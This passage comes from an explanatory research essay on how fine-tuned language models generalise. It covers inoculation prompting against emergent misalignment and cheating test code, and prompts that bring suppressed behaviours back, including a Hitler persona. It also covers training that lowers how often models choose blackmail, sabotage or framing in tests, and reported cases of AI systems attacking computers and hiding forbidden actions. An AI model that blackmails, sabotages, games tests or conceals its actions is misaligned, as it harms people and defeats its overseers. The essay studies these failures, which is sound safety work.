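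The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code, cheating at tasks, or unpopular tastes in art and music. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often had a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors didn't work, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

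Tan and colleagues also changed what an instruction meant to a small Qwen model, by training it to write in capitals whenever its instructions said it was Alice. After this training, telling the model that it was Alice worked as an inoculation against capitals, which it hadn't before. They think an inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising, so that training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits the Bayesian calculation, because an answer that the careful character was likely to give anyway is little evidence against that character.

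Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four unwanted behaviours, including flattery, toxic replies and code written only to pass the visible test. They trained one model entirely on such code. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, it wrote correct solutions more often after training than before.

If the theory is right, instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly in the original model should be better inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of five comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth is harder to explain because the Qwen model never wrote cheating code in response to any of the instructions, yet some of them inoculated it well. Perhaps those instructions made cheating more likely but still too rare to observe. Wording can also matter more than the theory suggests.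 "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Another difficulty is that the calculation with two characters doesn't predict that Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. If an instruction to be evil explained the flawed code, the models should have been no more likely to write flawed code for ordinary users than to misbehave in other ways. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction protected against broad malice because that is what it described. The result is useful if developers want to keep the narrow behaviour.

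The calculation also gives a reason for caution about large training sets. With a ratio of 1.125, the malicious character would be ahead after 59 independent examples, and a typical set has thousands. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because training examples from one source are far from independent and a network changes little once it predicts them well. But in early experiments on two of their tasks, Wichers and colleagues found signs that inoculation became less effective with longer training. They attribute this to training gradually overriding the model's original understanding of the instruction.

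### Behaviour that returns in certain contexts

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place for some prompts. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that training with GPT-4.1 and got the same result on the usual questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.3 per cent of the questions presented this way.

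Some of this is expected from inoculation, since a model that has learned to misbehave only on request will misbehave when asked. But Dubiński and colleagues also brought the behaviour back with harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be as truthful as possible, and even with instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

One experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a love of Wagner. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a prompt used the same unusual format as the training questions. To inoculate new models, the researchers trained them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when the instruction was absent, but did so nearly every time it was present. They also did so fairly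 often when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters.

If the models had inferred "adopt an odd character when asked to", that last instruction should have stopped them. Similarity explains the result more easily, because the two instructions share most of their words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also supports this explanation. The prompts that brought inoculated behaviour back most strongly produced internal activity closest to that of the inoculation prompt. This closeness predicted the behaviour's return better than the similarity of the texts did.

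The result doesn't rule out a Bayesian explanation, because the training examples didn't show how the instruction's meaning related to the answers. They also fit the concept "do this when an instruction mentions roleplaying and unexpected characters". Developers could separate this concept from the intended one by adding examples in which a similar instruction forbids the behaviour and the model behaves normally. If the behaviour still returned after many varied examples of this kind, the Bayesian explanation would be much less plausible.

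Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the model writes its own training answers. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully, filtered its answers, and fine-tuned it on those that remained, keeping the same instruction. Such answers should be fairly probable under the model, since it had just produced them. With the instruction present, about 12 per cent of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, compared with about 22 per cent when another model had written the training answers. With harmless or opposite instructions, there was no misalignment. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Across a range of training sets for those two models, training answers that were less probable under the model before fine-tuning led to more misalignment of this kind.

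The theory therefore predicts fairly well when a training example will do less damage, but it does not predict that the damage will disappear entirely. Developers who test a model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss the remaining damage.

### Stating the concept and its reasons

Developers can also try to tell a model which concept they intend. Examples of good behaviour alone don't identify it, because a model that declines to blackmail someone in training could be following a general principle or only a rule about blackmail.

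Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reasons help. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then gave the model a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and measured how often it took that option.

| Training examples | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
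| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were much less like the tests than the other training examples were. In the tests, the model itself faced a dilemma and could act through tools, whereas in the advice examples a user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on situations like the tests lowered the rate on the tests but didn't improve results on separate audits.

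The Bayesian account explains this result better than surface similarity does, since a learner that relied on similarity should have gained most from the examples closest to the tests. A character who merely avoids blackmail is unlikely to explain at length why deceiving people is wrong, so an answer with such an explanation favours the broader concept. An answer that just declines is about equally likely under either concept.

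However, the comparison isn't clean, because Claude had also rewritten the answers in the advice set to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training, so the content of the answers mattered far more than the fact that they gave advice. The training may also have taught the model a procedure rather than a concept. In one example after training, it listed five options, including blackmail, and considered each in turn. A model that has learned to do this may choose better in many situations without having inferred anything about its own character.

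Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations of an AI before it sees any examples of good behaviour. They trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none written with the tests in mind. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In Bayesian terms, the documents change the prior. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour supports this reading, because it misbehaved more often when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it then relied on what it had learned about AI systems in general.

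A prior should matter most when the examples are consistent with several concepts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on documents about different model specs, which describe how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The resulting models could have different values. The fine-tuning examples alone can't explain this difference, which a Bayesian would expect.

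When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model learned the facts less well. This is harder to explain than some of the other results with documents, because the information was nearly the same, and a learner that responded only to what its evidence implied would have learned about as much from either form. The researchers suggest that the questions and answers may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

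Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments are consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues report the best of many data sets, and several of the others had little effect. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Stating the reasons for good behaviour can make it generalise further than examples alone, but nobody can yet predict how far.

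### Asking when the concept is unclear

If the examples leave two concepts open, the model doesn't have to guess. Let p be the probability that its preferred action is right, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of asking a person. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)L, so the model should ask if

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the old reports. "Old" probably means more than a year old, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it means replaced by a newer version. If deleting the wrong report is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, then deleting a two-year-old report that has no newer version is on average 5 times as bad as asking, so the assistant should ask. It needn't ask about a two-year-old report that has a newer version, because both concepts include it. The user's answer is also a deciding case, so the assistant will need to ask less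 often in future.

The rule works only if the learner's probabilities are right. In the number game, a learner that has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 and assumes strong sampling gives 12 a probability of 0.0004. With the same costs, it would reject 12 without asking. Under weak sampling the probability is one half, so the learner should ask. A model that wrongly treats its examples as random draws from the concept will therefore fail to ask when a question would be most useful.

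Developers can check a model's stated confidence by testing whether it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives its confidence as 90 per cent. A model that has inferred the wrong concept will still pass if the check uses cases like those in training, because the rival concepts give the same answers on them. CoinRun's agent could have been rightly confident of earning the reward on every training level, but that confidence would not have been evidence of how it would do on a level with the coin in the middle.

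A model's statements about its own values may also be unreliable. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code gave harmful answers but always identified with the description of an aligned system. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks.

A more direct method is to train several models on the same examples and have the system ask for clarification whenever they disagree. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this could reveal real ambiguity. They trained their inoculated models on identical data from different random starting points. When they added the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did up to 90 per cent of the time. A developer who had trained only one of them might have missed the problem.

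Agreement among the models is less informative because they may all share the same bias. If colour is easier for networks to learn than shape, as it seems to have been for Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, ten networks could all choose the yellow gem. Lee and colleagues' penalty for agreement is meant to prevent this, but it creates too much disagreement. For almost any new case, the concepts that fit the examples will include some that disagree, just as half of the sets that contain 16, 8, 2 and 64 also contain 12 and half do not. A system that considered every such concept would ask about almost every case, so its developers still need to decide which concepts are plausible enough to justify a question.
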